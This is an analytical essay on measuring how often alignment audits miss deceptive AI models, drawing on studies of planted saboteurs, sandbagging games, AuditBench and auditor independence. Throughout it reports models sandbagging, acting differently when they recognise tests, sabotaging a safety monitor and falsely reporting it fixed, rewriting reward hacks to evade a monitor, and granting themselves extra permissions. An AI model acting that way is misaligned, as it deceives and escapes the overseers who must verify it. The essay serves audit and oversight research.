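An auditor can combine these methods to estimate how much a model's behaviour depends on whether a session looks like a test. The auditor starts with tasks in which the model sometimes misbehaves visibly, such as by taking forbidden shortcuts. Each task needs at least two versions, one in the usual audit form and one made as realistic as possible. If the model never misbehaves in either version, the auditor can't calculate a ratio between the two rates of misbehaviour. A third version can state openly that it is a test, and a fourth can instead include an unrelated line of the same length as that statement, as a control.

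Before graders read the transcripts, the auditor should remove any lines that reveal which version they are reading. A separate judge should also compare the realistic versions with real transcripts. If the judge can still easily tell them apart, the measured gap in behaviour is probably too small, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests and behaved well in both.

Let $k$ be the rate of misbehaviour in the audit form divided by the rate in the realistic form. Let $d$ be the chance that one audit session would expose a deceptive model if it behaved as it does in real use. If the model reduces its deception in tests by the same factor as its shortcuts, the miss probability for $n$ independent sessions is

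$$m=(1-kd)^n.$$

Suppose an auditor initially put the probability that a model is deceptive at 20% and has since run 200 clean sessions. The auditor estimates that a deceptive model would deceive someone in 3% of such sessions in real use and that reviewers would notice half of those deceptions, so $d$ is 1.5%. If the model behaved the same in tests, the miss probability would be 4.9%, and the auditor's suspicion would fall to 1.2%, assuming no false alarms.

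The auditor now runs 400 tasks in both forms. The model takes a forbidden shortcut in 40 of the realistic sessions but only 10 of the audit sessions, so $k$ is 0.25. The miss probability rises to 47%, so the suspicion should have fallen only to 10.5%. Because the counts are small, the 95% confidence interval for $k$ is about 0.13 to 0.49, which puts the suspicion between 5% and 15%.

The ratio for shortcuts may not hold for deception, because a model could take shortcuts in a test but never deceive anyone there. If the auditor thinks 30% of deceptive models would behave perfectly in all 200 sessions, the miss probability becomes $0.3+0.7\times0.47$, or 63%. The table compares this result with two ways of improving the audit.

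| Audit, if every session is clean | Deceivers that would never slip | Miss probability | Probability of deception afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 sessions in the usual form | 30% | 63% | 13.6% |
| 800 sessions in the usual form | 30% | 33% | 7.7% |
| 200 realistic sessions | 10% | 14% | 3.5% |

Running four times as many sessions makes up for the measured gap but does not help catch the 30% of deceivers that would never slip. The last row assumes that the realistic sessions close the gap completely and also fool two-thirds of those deceivers. If they closed the gap but fooled none of those deceivers, the suspicion would be 7.7%, the same as after 800 sessions in the usual form.

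## Measuring how often audits miss a deceptive model

The calculation for 200 audit sessions relied on guesses about how often a deceptive model would deceive someone and how often reviewers would notice. Auditors can replace these guesses with counts by rehearsing the audit. One team trains some models to hide something and leaves others honest. A second team audits them all without knowing which are which. The share of deceptive models that pass is an estimate of the miss probability $m$, and the share of honest models that fail is an estimate of the false alarm probability $f$.

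The rehearsal has to match the real audit closely in time, tools and access, or the estimated miss rate won't apply to the real audit. It also has to include honest models, because a team that flags every model would miss no deceptive ones even if it couldn't tell the two apart.

### Three misses in twenty

Suppose auditors examine 20 planted models and 20 honest ones. They pass 3 of the planted models and fail 1 of the honest ones. The estimates are 15% for $m$ and 5% for $f$, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.95/0.15, or 6.3. A clean audit of a new model would then lower the probability of deception from 20% to 3.8%.

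Twenty models is a small sample. The upper limit of the exact 95% interval for $m$ is the value $m_U$ at which three or fewer misses would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{20}{i}\,m_U^{\,i}\,(1-m_U)^{20-i}=0.025.$$

Solving this gives 37.9%. The lower limit, at which three or more misses would occur 2.5% of the time, is 3.2%.

The interval for the likelihood ratio also has to allow for the uncertainty in $f$. A standard approximation uses the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error depends on how many models of each kind passed:

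$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{19}-\tfrac{1}{20}}=0.53.$$

Moving 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a ratio between 2.2 and 18. A clean audit could therefore lower the 20% suspicion to anywhere between 10% and 1.4%. The approximation is rough with so few misses, but it shows that 20 models are too few for a precise estimate.

An auditor who needs a single figure should average over the plausible values of $m$. If every value seemed equally likely before the rehearsal, the chance that another planted model would pass is $(3+1)/(20+2)$, or 18%. The same rule gives a 91% chance that another honest model would pass. An honest model is then five times as likely to pass as a planted one, and the suspicion falls to 4.8%.

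Even if the auditors had caught all 20 planted models, the one-sided 95% upper limit on $m$ would be 14%. To bring that limit below 1%, they would have to catch all of at least 299 planted models.

### Blind audits with people

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and keep it secret, then asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an automated investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and use white-box tools, which examine the model's internal activity. It succeeded 42% of the time, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. These results show how often auditors miss this one model, which may be unusually easy or hard to catch.

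AISI and its partners ran a harder game, in which the auditors also had to avoid false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Some models also had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could train them. The table shows how likely the auditors thought each model was to be sandbagging.

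| Model | What it did | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the only model the auditors cleared was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues rightly say that the sample is too small to estimate error rates. Taken literally, these counts would imply that any model that passes is a sandbagger. The auditors may also have overstated their confidence, because they could win only by giving every sandbagger at least a 90% chance of being one.

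The auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and on prompts meant to bring out hidden ability. They found nothing in Cedar's transcripts because its makers had trained it to answer like a weaker model. Prompting raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's. Yew was a small honest model padded to look like a large one, and the auditors became suspicious when it did worse than they expected.

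White-box probes did better. These simple classifiers read a model's internal activity, in this case for signs of dishonesty. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the readings.

Training was the most effective method. The auditors trained Cedar on a single correct solution to a test problem, and its scores jumped. The same method would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points on the test where it sandbagged, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. Training on other tests had no effect on Oak.

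A jump in scores after training doesn't prove sandbagging, since the same kind of training raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to settle whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a precaution but warn that a model with its own reasons to underperform might resist it.

The result also depended on how hard the other team tried. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the auditors raised no false alarms, caught one of the two sandbagging models and were moderately suspicious of the other.

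Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made its deception checks return nothing and reported the problem fixed. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the models and classified all five correctly.

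This result only weakly supports Anthropic's use of such audits in its risk assessments. The audits caught all three planted models, which puts the 95% upper limit on the miss probability at $1-0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%, and that limit applies only to models that sabotage as openly as these did.

The automated agent on its own would have missed two of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but its overall report on those two models left it out. The two models' average scores didn't stand out either, partly because even the benign versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models.

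In both games, the auditors failed to use some of the evidence they had. AISI's auditors didn't trust probe readings that were accurate, and Anthropic's agent missed clear cases of sabotage because it relied on averages. The miss probability in Bayes' rule therefore has to describe the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the tools' results.

### Comparing tools on 56 planted models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

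An AI investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the hidden behaviour. The last column of this table is calculated by counting a failed attempt as a clean audit and assuming no false alarms.

| Tools and planted models | Attempts that missed | A 20% suspicion falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, models trained on documents, weaker concealment | 13% | 3.2% |
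| Best tool, all models | 42% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary chat, all models | 65% | 13.9% |
| Average over tools, models trained on conversations, stronger concealment | 78% | 16.3% |

The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text. It didn't need access to the audited model's internal activity. White-box tools, which do need that access, raised average success on the easiest group of models from 40% to 47% but slightly lowered it on models with stronger concealment. One white-box tool, which steered the model towards honesty, lowered overall success from 36% to 22%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

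These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat, and in 14 using an activation oracle, a white-box tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. But no white-box tool helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The investigator caught those by having the model write the user's messages. The invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, which hinted at what the training conversations had contained. An auditor without the training data can sometimes recover part of it this way.

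AuditBench is better for comparing tools than for estimating $m$ in a real audit. The investigator knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, and false alarms could not be counted because no honest models were included. The 56 models also share one base model and 14 behaviours, so they provide less information than 56 independent models would.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often auditors miss sabotage and how often they wrongly suspect it, with a person playing the deceiver. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and produced twelve sabotaged versions. In 104 audits of 90 minutes each, people with AI assistants examined the records. They thought sabotage more likely than not in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged work and 17 of 49 audits of honest work.

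The miss probability was therefore 45% and the false alarm probability 35%, for a likelihood ratio of 1.4. A clean verdict would lower a 20% suspicion only to 14.8%. Even that reduction may be too large, since the auditors' overall ability to distinguish sabotaged from honest records was not significantly better than chance. The best AI auditors probably did better. Given one sabotaged and one honest record, Claude Fable 5.1 would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 73% of the time, compared with 59% for people.

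The test may have been harder for the auditors than real life in one respect, because the saboteur already knew each experiment's honest result and could plan around it. But the auditors also had an advantage, because they knew that about half the records were sabotaged and so had good reason to look hard.

### Whether planted models resemble real deceivers

Smith and colleagues doubt that planted models provide the examples needed to test for strategic deception. Researchers have to know something about a model's beliefs and aims to label it strategically deceptive, but ordinary training shapes what a model does and may leave its beliefs unchanged. Smith and colleagues think some earlier AISI models, which were trained to underperform on cue, probably did so only by reflex.

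Researchers can try to give a model a known belief by training it on invented documents, and then train it to lie about that belief. But they still have to check whether the model acquired the belief, which is as hard as finding out what any other model believes. If they also train the model to conceal the belief, it may stop showing the behaviour they would use to check.

This could seriously distort an estimate of $m$. Suppose only 10 of the 20 planted models in the first example plan their deceptions, and all three misses are among them. The estimated miss probability for planners is then 30%, with an interval from 7% to 65%, compared with 15% for the rehearsal as a whole.

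One reply is that a label can describe behaviour alone. Taylor and colleagues counted a model as a sandbagger if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a secret cue. Researchers can verify this without knowing what the model believes, and a hidden ability is dangerous whether the model conceals it reflexively or deliberately. This is a good answer for dangerous-capability tests, but it doesn't show that a method that detects reflexive concealment will also detect deliberate concealment.

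Planted models sometimes show signs that their behaviour is more than a reflex. Many AuditBench models admitted their hidden behaviour until researchers trained them not to, which Sheshadri and colleagues take as evidence that the models were aware of it. Cedar's probe readings were higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the secret cue. But probe readings can't prove this. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that deception probes also raise false alarms on honest text that shares surface features with deceptive text, such as high stakes or a villainous character.

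Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents that act as well as talk. If an agent's actions repeatedly contradict its reports, researchers have better grounds for inferring what it believed.

Even with the right labels, models deliberately trained to be deceptive may be easier or harder to catch than models that became deceptive naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to show the same harmless quirks in seven ways and matched how often the quirks appeared. With white-box tools, a quirk was often much easier to detect after some kinds of training than after others. Quirks were often hardest to detect when they were mixed into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. A miss probability measured on models with a quirk added at the end of training could therefore be too low.

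Damage from training can have the opposite effect. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that some published planted models had lost much of their ability to hold an ordinary conversation. The logit lens, a white-box tool that translates a model's internal activity into likely words, tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general ability. An auditor who tested the tool only on damaged models might underrate it.

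Both findings are correlations or comparisons in small models, so neither provides a correction factor for a real audit. They are a reason to plant deception in several ways, check each model for damage and report the miss probability for each group separately. If nobody knows which group a natural deceiver would resemble, the highest miss probability is a safer guide than the average. But planted models can't be used to estimate how many deceivers are of a kind that nobody has thought to plant, so undetectable deceivers still limit how much a clean audit can lower belief that a system is deceptive.

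### When miss probabilities multiply

Suppose transcript review misses 40% of planted deceptive models and a probe misses 30%. If their misses are independent among deceptive models, both methods miss a deceptive model 12% of the time. Two clean results then lower a 20% probability of deception to 2.9%, assuming no false alarms. The auditors can check whether the misses are independent by using both methods on the same 20 planted models.

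| | Review catches | Review misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe catches | 11 | 3 |
| Probe misses | 1 | 5 |

Five models in this example escape both methods, so the combined miss probability is 25%, and the suspicion falls only to 5.9%. The probe misses 6 of the 20 planted models, but 5 of the 8 that got past the review. The second factor in the multiplication has to be that conditional rate:

$$m_{AB}=m_A\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses, deceptive}).$$

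Even if the two methods make unrelated errors on honest models, they may both miss the same deceptive model, because whatever hides it from one method may also hide it from the other. Auditors should count how many honest models fail at least one test. If each method falsely flags 10% of them, using both could falsely flag up to 20%.

In Shenoy and colleagues' study, auditors tended to miss the same sabotage. The sabotaged experiments contained 33 acts of sabotage, and an auditor who encountered one failed to identify it, even partly, 74% of the time. Between three and six people audited each experiment. If their misses had been independent, about a quarter of the acts would have escaped everyone, but 16 of the 33 did. Some sabotage was hard for everyone to see, so more auditors of the same kind would have helped less than one would expect from the individual miss rate.

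A different kind of auditor can help more. One AI model fully identified two acts of sabotage that no person had identified even partly. In AuditBench, an investigator using ordinary chat and one that also had transcripts from Petri each missed about 40% of the time over two behaviours. The chat investigator did badly on excessive deference to users and well on a hidden concern for animal welfare, while the other did better on deference and worse on animal welfare. If separate attempts on each behaviour are independent, using both investigators would reduce the miss rate to about 15%, slightly below the product of their overall miss rates. The contrast between the investigators is unusually clear on these behaviours, so the gain would probably be smaller on others.

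### Reasoning that auditors can read

Many audit methods depend on a model's written reasoning, which can reveal a plan that its actions don't. One of Anthropic's planted saboteurs wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal, and considered whether refusing an unauthorised request would earn it enough trust to do more damage later. It then correctly refused the request, so a reviewer who saw only its reply would have had no reason to suspect it.

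Smith and colleagues consider written plans good evidence of deception in current models, because the most sophisticated cases they know of rely on them. But if researchers label a model deceptive only when it writes down a plan, they will count models that deceive without writing one as honest. An audit method could then score perfectly in a rehearsal and still miss every such model.

That gap is becoming more serious. AISI reported in December 2026 that leading models can solve more hard problems without written reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning reveals. When AISI told models to break out of weak simulated environments, newer models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI concluded that no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning. A model that can hide a plan may not do so, but an auditor can no longer assume that a difficult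 deception must appear in writing.

Suppose a review of written reasoning misses 20% of planted models that write their plans down and all of those that don't. If every real deceiver wrote down its plan, a clean review would lower a 20% probability of deception to 4.8%. If only half did, the review would miss 60% of deceivers, and a clean result would lower the probability only to 13%.

Auditors can measure this dependence by giving one group the full transcripts of the planted models and another group the same transcripts with the reasoning removed. If the second group misses many more of the planted models, the audit depends heavily on readable reasoning, and the auditors need to repeat the rehearsal with models planted to deceive without writing their plans down.

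## Discounting for retraining and for interested reporting

A developer whose model fails an audit will usually retrain the model and run the audit again. If the model then passes, the retraining may have removed the deception or only taught the model to hide it from this audit.

Let $h$ be the probability that one round of retraining removes the deception, and $c$ the probability that it leaves the deception in place but hides it from the test. Otherwise the model fails again and the developer retrains it again. The probability that the model which finally passes is still deceptive is a sum over the rounds:

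$$c+(1-h-c)\,c+(1-h-c)^2\,c+\dots=\frac{c}{c+h}.$$

With $h=0.6$ and $c=0.1$, this is 14%. With $h=0.6$ and $c=0.3$, it is 33%.

An outsider learns nothing from the final pass, because the developer would have kept retraining until the model passed. If the prior probability of deception is 20% and an audit catches 90% of deceptive models at the first attempt, with no false alarms, a pass would lower the probability to 2.4% if the developer scrapped every model that failed. If the developer instead retrains each failed model until it passes, the probability is 4.6% when $c$ is 0.1 and 8% when $c$ is 0.3. With retraining, the whole drop from 20% comes from the deception that retraining removed. If retraining never removed any, every model would still eventually pass and the probability would stay at 20%.

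An outsider therefore needs to know how many earlier audits the model failed. Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and $h$ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.1. A model that passes after one round of retraining has a 22% chance of being deceptive. One that passes only after four rounds has a 44% chance, because repeated failures suggest that retraining seldom removes this kind of deception.

Nobody has measured $c$ for a real audit, but it can't be negligible, since a model that OpenAI penalized for visibly deceptive reasoning learned to hide the signs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, gives some idea of how much repeated attempts help a model conceal reward hacks, which exploit flaws in how its work is scored. Anthropic took transcripts of hacks that its training monitor reliably detected and asked the model to rewrite them to look less suspicious. After one attempt, the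 monitor still rated every hack as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between them, it got about 40% of the hacks rated as less than severe.

Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. A developer that retrained its model until the monitor stopped flagging it would be much closer to that condition. Even for that developer, the 40% would not be an estimate of $c$, because rewriting a transcript is different from changing a model through training.

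### Training that resembles the test

Training can also spoil an audit before the model has failed any test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on prompts that resembled honeypots, including some like those in its own misalignment tests. It did not do this with Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*. It instead trained Opus 4.5 on conversations in which a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution, and tested it in scenarios where the model acted as an agent.

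After the change, Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's evaluations, though the British study of research sabotage found a lower rate in an early version of Opus 4.5. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the models' recognition of tests, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often and Opus 4.5 hardly changed. One would expect this difference if Sonnet 4.5 had learned to behave well partly by recognising honeypots. It isn't proof, because the models differ in other ways and Anthropic may have changed other parts of the training too, but it is a good reason to give Sonnet 4.5's clean results on honeypots less weight.

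Developers now disclose some of this contamination, though their first account may be wrong. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its documentation for Opus 4.5, which had said that the company trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Anthropic had also trained it on the public test set. The company replaced a chart of scores on that test set with one of scores on a semi-private set, which it had kept out of training.

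The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview states that Anthropic built no close copies of its alignment tests for use in training, and that it used canary strings, unique markers placed in test files, to keep public test data out of training. It also discloses that, because of an error, the software that assigned rewards could see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, so the training may have rewarded reasoning that looked good. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the model's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an auditor who relies on reading the reasoning of any of the three models should allow for a higher probability of missing deception.

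### Keeping some tests back

A held-out test is one that the developer never uses in training or to decide whether a fix has worked. Anthropic says it holds out its audits and monitoring. When these reveal a problem, staff build a simple, separate test that reproduces it and try out fixes against that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the audits and monitoring nor the separate test.

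Consider a model that has passed after retraining with $h=0.6$ and $c=0.3$, so that the probability of deception is 33%. If a held-out test catches 80% of the models that learned to hide from the first test, a clean result lowers the probability to 9%. If learning to hide from the first test also helps models pass the held-out test, so that the held-out test catches only 40% of them, a clean result lowers the probability only to 23%. The held-out test is most informative when it differs from the first in whatever the model learned to recognise.

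A held-out test also loses value with use. If a developer retrains whenever the model fails the test, then runs it again, the test becomes part of the training loop. Anthropic's outer layer is partly inside that loop too, because audit findings influence later training. Anthropic tries to limit this effect by working out the cause of a subtle problem before fixing it, which took several months for a tendency to resort to blackmail. It has left some behaviour alone, such as the model's readiness to report wrongdoing, because it hasn't done the analysis that a principled fix would need.

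In early internal use, Mythos Preview gave itself extra permissions and worked around obstacles destructively. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and deliberately made them unlike its tests. The tasks did not reward finishing the job, since such a reward might have taught the model to break the rules more discreetly. These are sensible ways to raise $h$ relative to $c$, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word that they worked. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game the published tests.

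### What a developer leaves out

A developer that commissions several audits can publish only the favourable results. Suppose an audit misses 30% of deceptive models and never fails an honest one. If a developer commissions one audit and it is clean, a reader who put the probability of deception at 20% should lower it to 7%. If the developer commissions five independent audits and publishes one clean report without mentioning the rest, the reader should lower it only to 17%, because a deceptive model has an 83% chance of passing at least one of the five.

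The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that this kind of selection should break down. Suppose every developer runs the same tests and knows its own score. If the public assumes that a silent developer has an average score, every developer with a better one will publish it. That lowers the average among the silent developers, which gives the best of them a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developers with the worst scores stay silent, so the public can treat silence as a sign of a bad score.

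The argument requires that the public knows the results exist, that developers can't falsify them, that publishing costs nothing, and that readers draw the inference. The first condition often fails for AI audits, since outsiders seldom know which tests a developer has run. Suppose, with the same audit and the same initial 20% probability of deception, that a developer would publish a clean result and hide a failure. If everyone knows that the developer ran the audit, silence proves deception. If there is a 90% chance that it did, silence raises the probability of deception to 65%. If the chance is 50%, the probability rises to 30%, and if it is 10%, to only 21%. Registering audits publicly before anyone knows the results would make silence much more informative.

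Publishing test details can also help people who want to misuse a model, and publishing internal data can help competitors. A developer may decide not to publish for these reasons whatever the result, so one with bad results can plausibly use them as an excuse.

Leaving out uncertainty can also mislead. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a true figure above two was plausible. The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two.

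Some omissions are unintentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search found three. Anthropic found a fourth only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, when it noticed a set that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no more of similar severity. A report based on the first search alone would have understated the number of incidents even though Anthropic intended to report them, and preparing evidence for an outsider helped to expose the gap.

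### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside auditor may also have reasons to please the company. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied this problem in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a treatment group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements.

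Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that the reforms made auditors report more truthfully and greatly reduced the share of plants that were wrongly passed. Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the reforms together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

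The effect of such pressure on an audit is easy to calculate. If the tests miss a share $m_0$ of deceptive models, and the auditor turns a failure into a clean report with probability $s$, the miss probability for the published report is

$$m=m_0+(1-m_0)\,s.$$

Suppose a deceptive system has a 10% chance of passing the audit ($m_0$). If the auditor is honest, a clean report lowers the probability that the system is deceptive from 20% to 2.4%. If the auditor hides one failure in ten, the probability falls only to 4.5%, and if it hides half of them, only to 12%. Better tests can't make up for this, because the chance that a deceptive system gets a clean report ($m$) is never lower than the share of failures the auditor hides ($s$).

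Rechecking audits can deter auditors from filing false reports. If an auditor gains 1 when a false clean report goes unexposed and loses 9 when someone exposes it, honesty is the better choice once the chance of exposure exceeds one in ten. Rechecking an AI audit would require the auditor to keep the transcripts and the exact version of the model, so that a second team could repeat a randomly chosen part of the work.

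The fall in pollution suggests that companies behave better when they expect an honest report. An AI developer that expects an honest report has a reason to fix its model before the audit. This helps if the fix removes the deception, but a developer that has already seen the audit's tests may instead train its model to pass them.

### The terms evaluators worked under in 2026

METR discloses the terms of its work for Anthropic, which varied widely within a few months. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on METR's behalf. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

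| METR's work for Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | The model for 10 business days, 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and one interview | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Veto it or redact any part |
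| Assessment of research speed, November | Extensive internal information | Redact anything not already public, though METR could disclose that it had |

The veto need not weaken the evidence from a published review. If a developer commissions one review and would block an unfavourable one, a deceptive model still gets a favourable review only when the evaluator misses the deception, so the veto doesn't change the miss probability. The veto matters if the developer has blocked other reviews that nobody knows about, or if the evaluator softens its findings to get them published. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review. That rules out softening at the last stage, but not caution from the start. A right to edit is more dangerous because it could turn an unfavourable report into a favourable one. The main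 protection is that METR has to approve the edited report.

In the November assessment, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR could say so and describe what was missing, so readers at least knew that the evidence existed, which is the condition that usually fails in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. But they couldn't treat the gaps simply as bad news, because Anthropic explained that the information might help other developers, which would be true whether or not it was favourable. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes, so its readers have much less to guess about.

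Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers will still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they won't have to trust every judgement call, and they can tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one.

Apollo Research negotiated somewhat different terms for a four-month assessment inside OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreement but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,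 had promised in September.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. It also says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but money can reach them in other ways. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The non-profit evaluator Transluce has done no paid evaluations, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees.

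METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 without payment, and did the same for Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access to the next model. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, an independence standard that a group of evaluators has adopted, can't prevent a developer from using future access as leverage, and that its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers. This doesn't show that any particular evaluator has shaded a report, but $s$ is unlikely to be exactly zero when developers choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants chose their own auditors before the reforms.

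### Audits required by law

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Large developers of the most advanced models must hire an auditor every year to check their internal controls and compliance with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the bill barred any financial interest between developer and auditor beyond the auditor's fee, which could not depend on the result. Developers must also provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published material, as WSGR Data Advisor notes.

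These auditors should see more than METR did in September, but the developer will still hire and pay them, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. They will also be checking compliance, so a developer could pass by following its published safety framework, even if its tests would miss most deceptive models.

The public will get only a high-level summary, due within 30 days, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Developers must keep the unredacted report while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to see it. A regulator that wanted to recheck the auditors' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would need some other way to obtain the report.

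## Working through one published assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains in detail how the company gets from clean audits to a judgement about risk. It came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report's section on misalignment assesses Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

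In this section, Anthropic is concerned that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could misuse that access in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might sabotage safety research, plant flaws in code to help future misaligned models, copy itself to outside computers, or undermine decisions within a major government.

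### From no evidence to low risk

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could plausibly influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. A model can therefore be misaligned even if everything it writes looks harmless. Misalignment is pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, in which case Anthropic would expect to see it in training or testing, and context-dependent if it occurs only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

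For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

$$\text{risk}=P(\text{it exists})\times\text{harm if it exists}\times\text{share of the harm not prevented}.$$

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement of the first two factors | Its judgement of whether it would prevent catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
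| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm from severe forms is low | Likely |

Most of these judgements depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Covert capabilities are a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it. If a model can't misbehave without leaving evidence, a lack of evidence counts strongly against misbehaviour. In Bayes' rule, the first claim is a reason to think the miss probability is small. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

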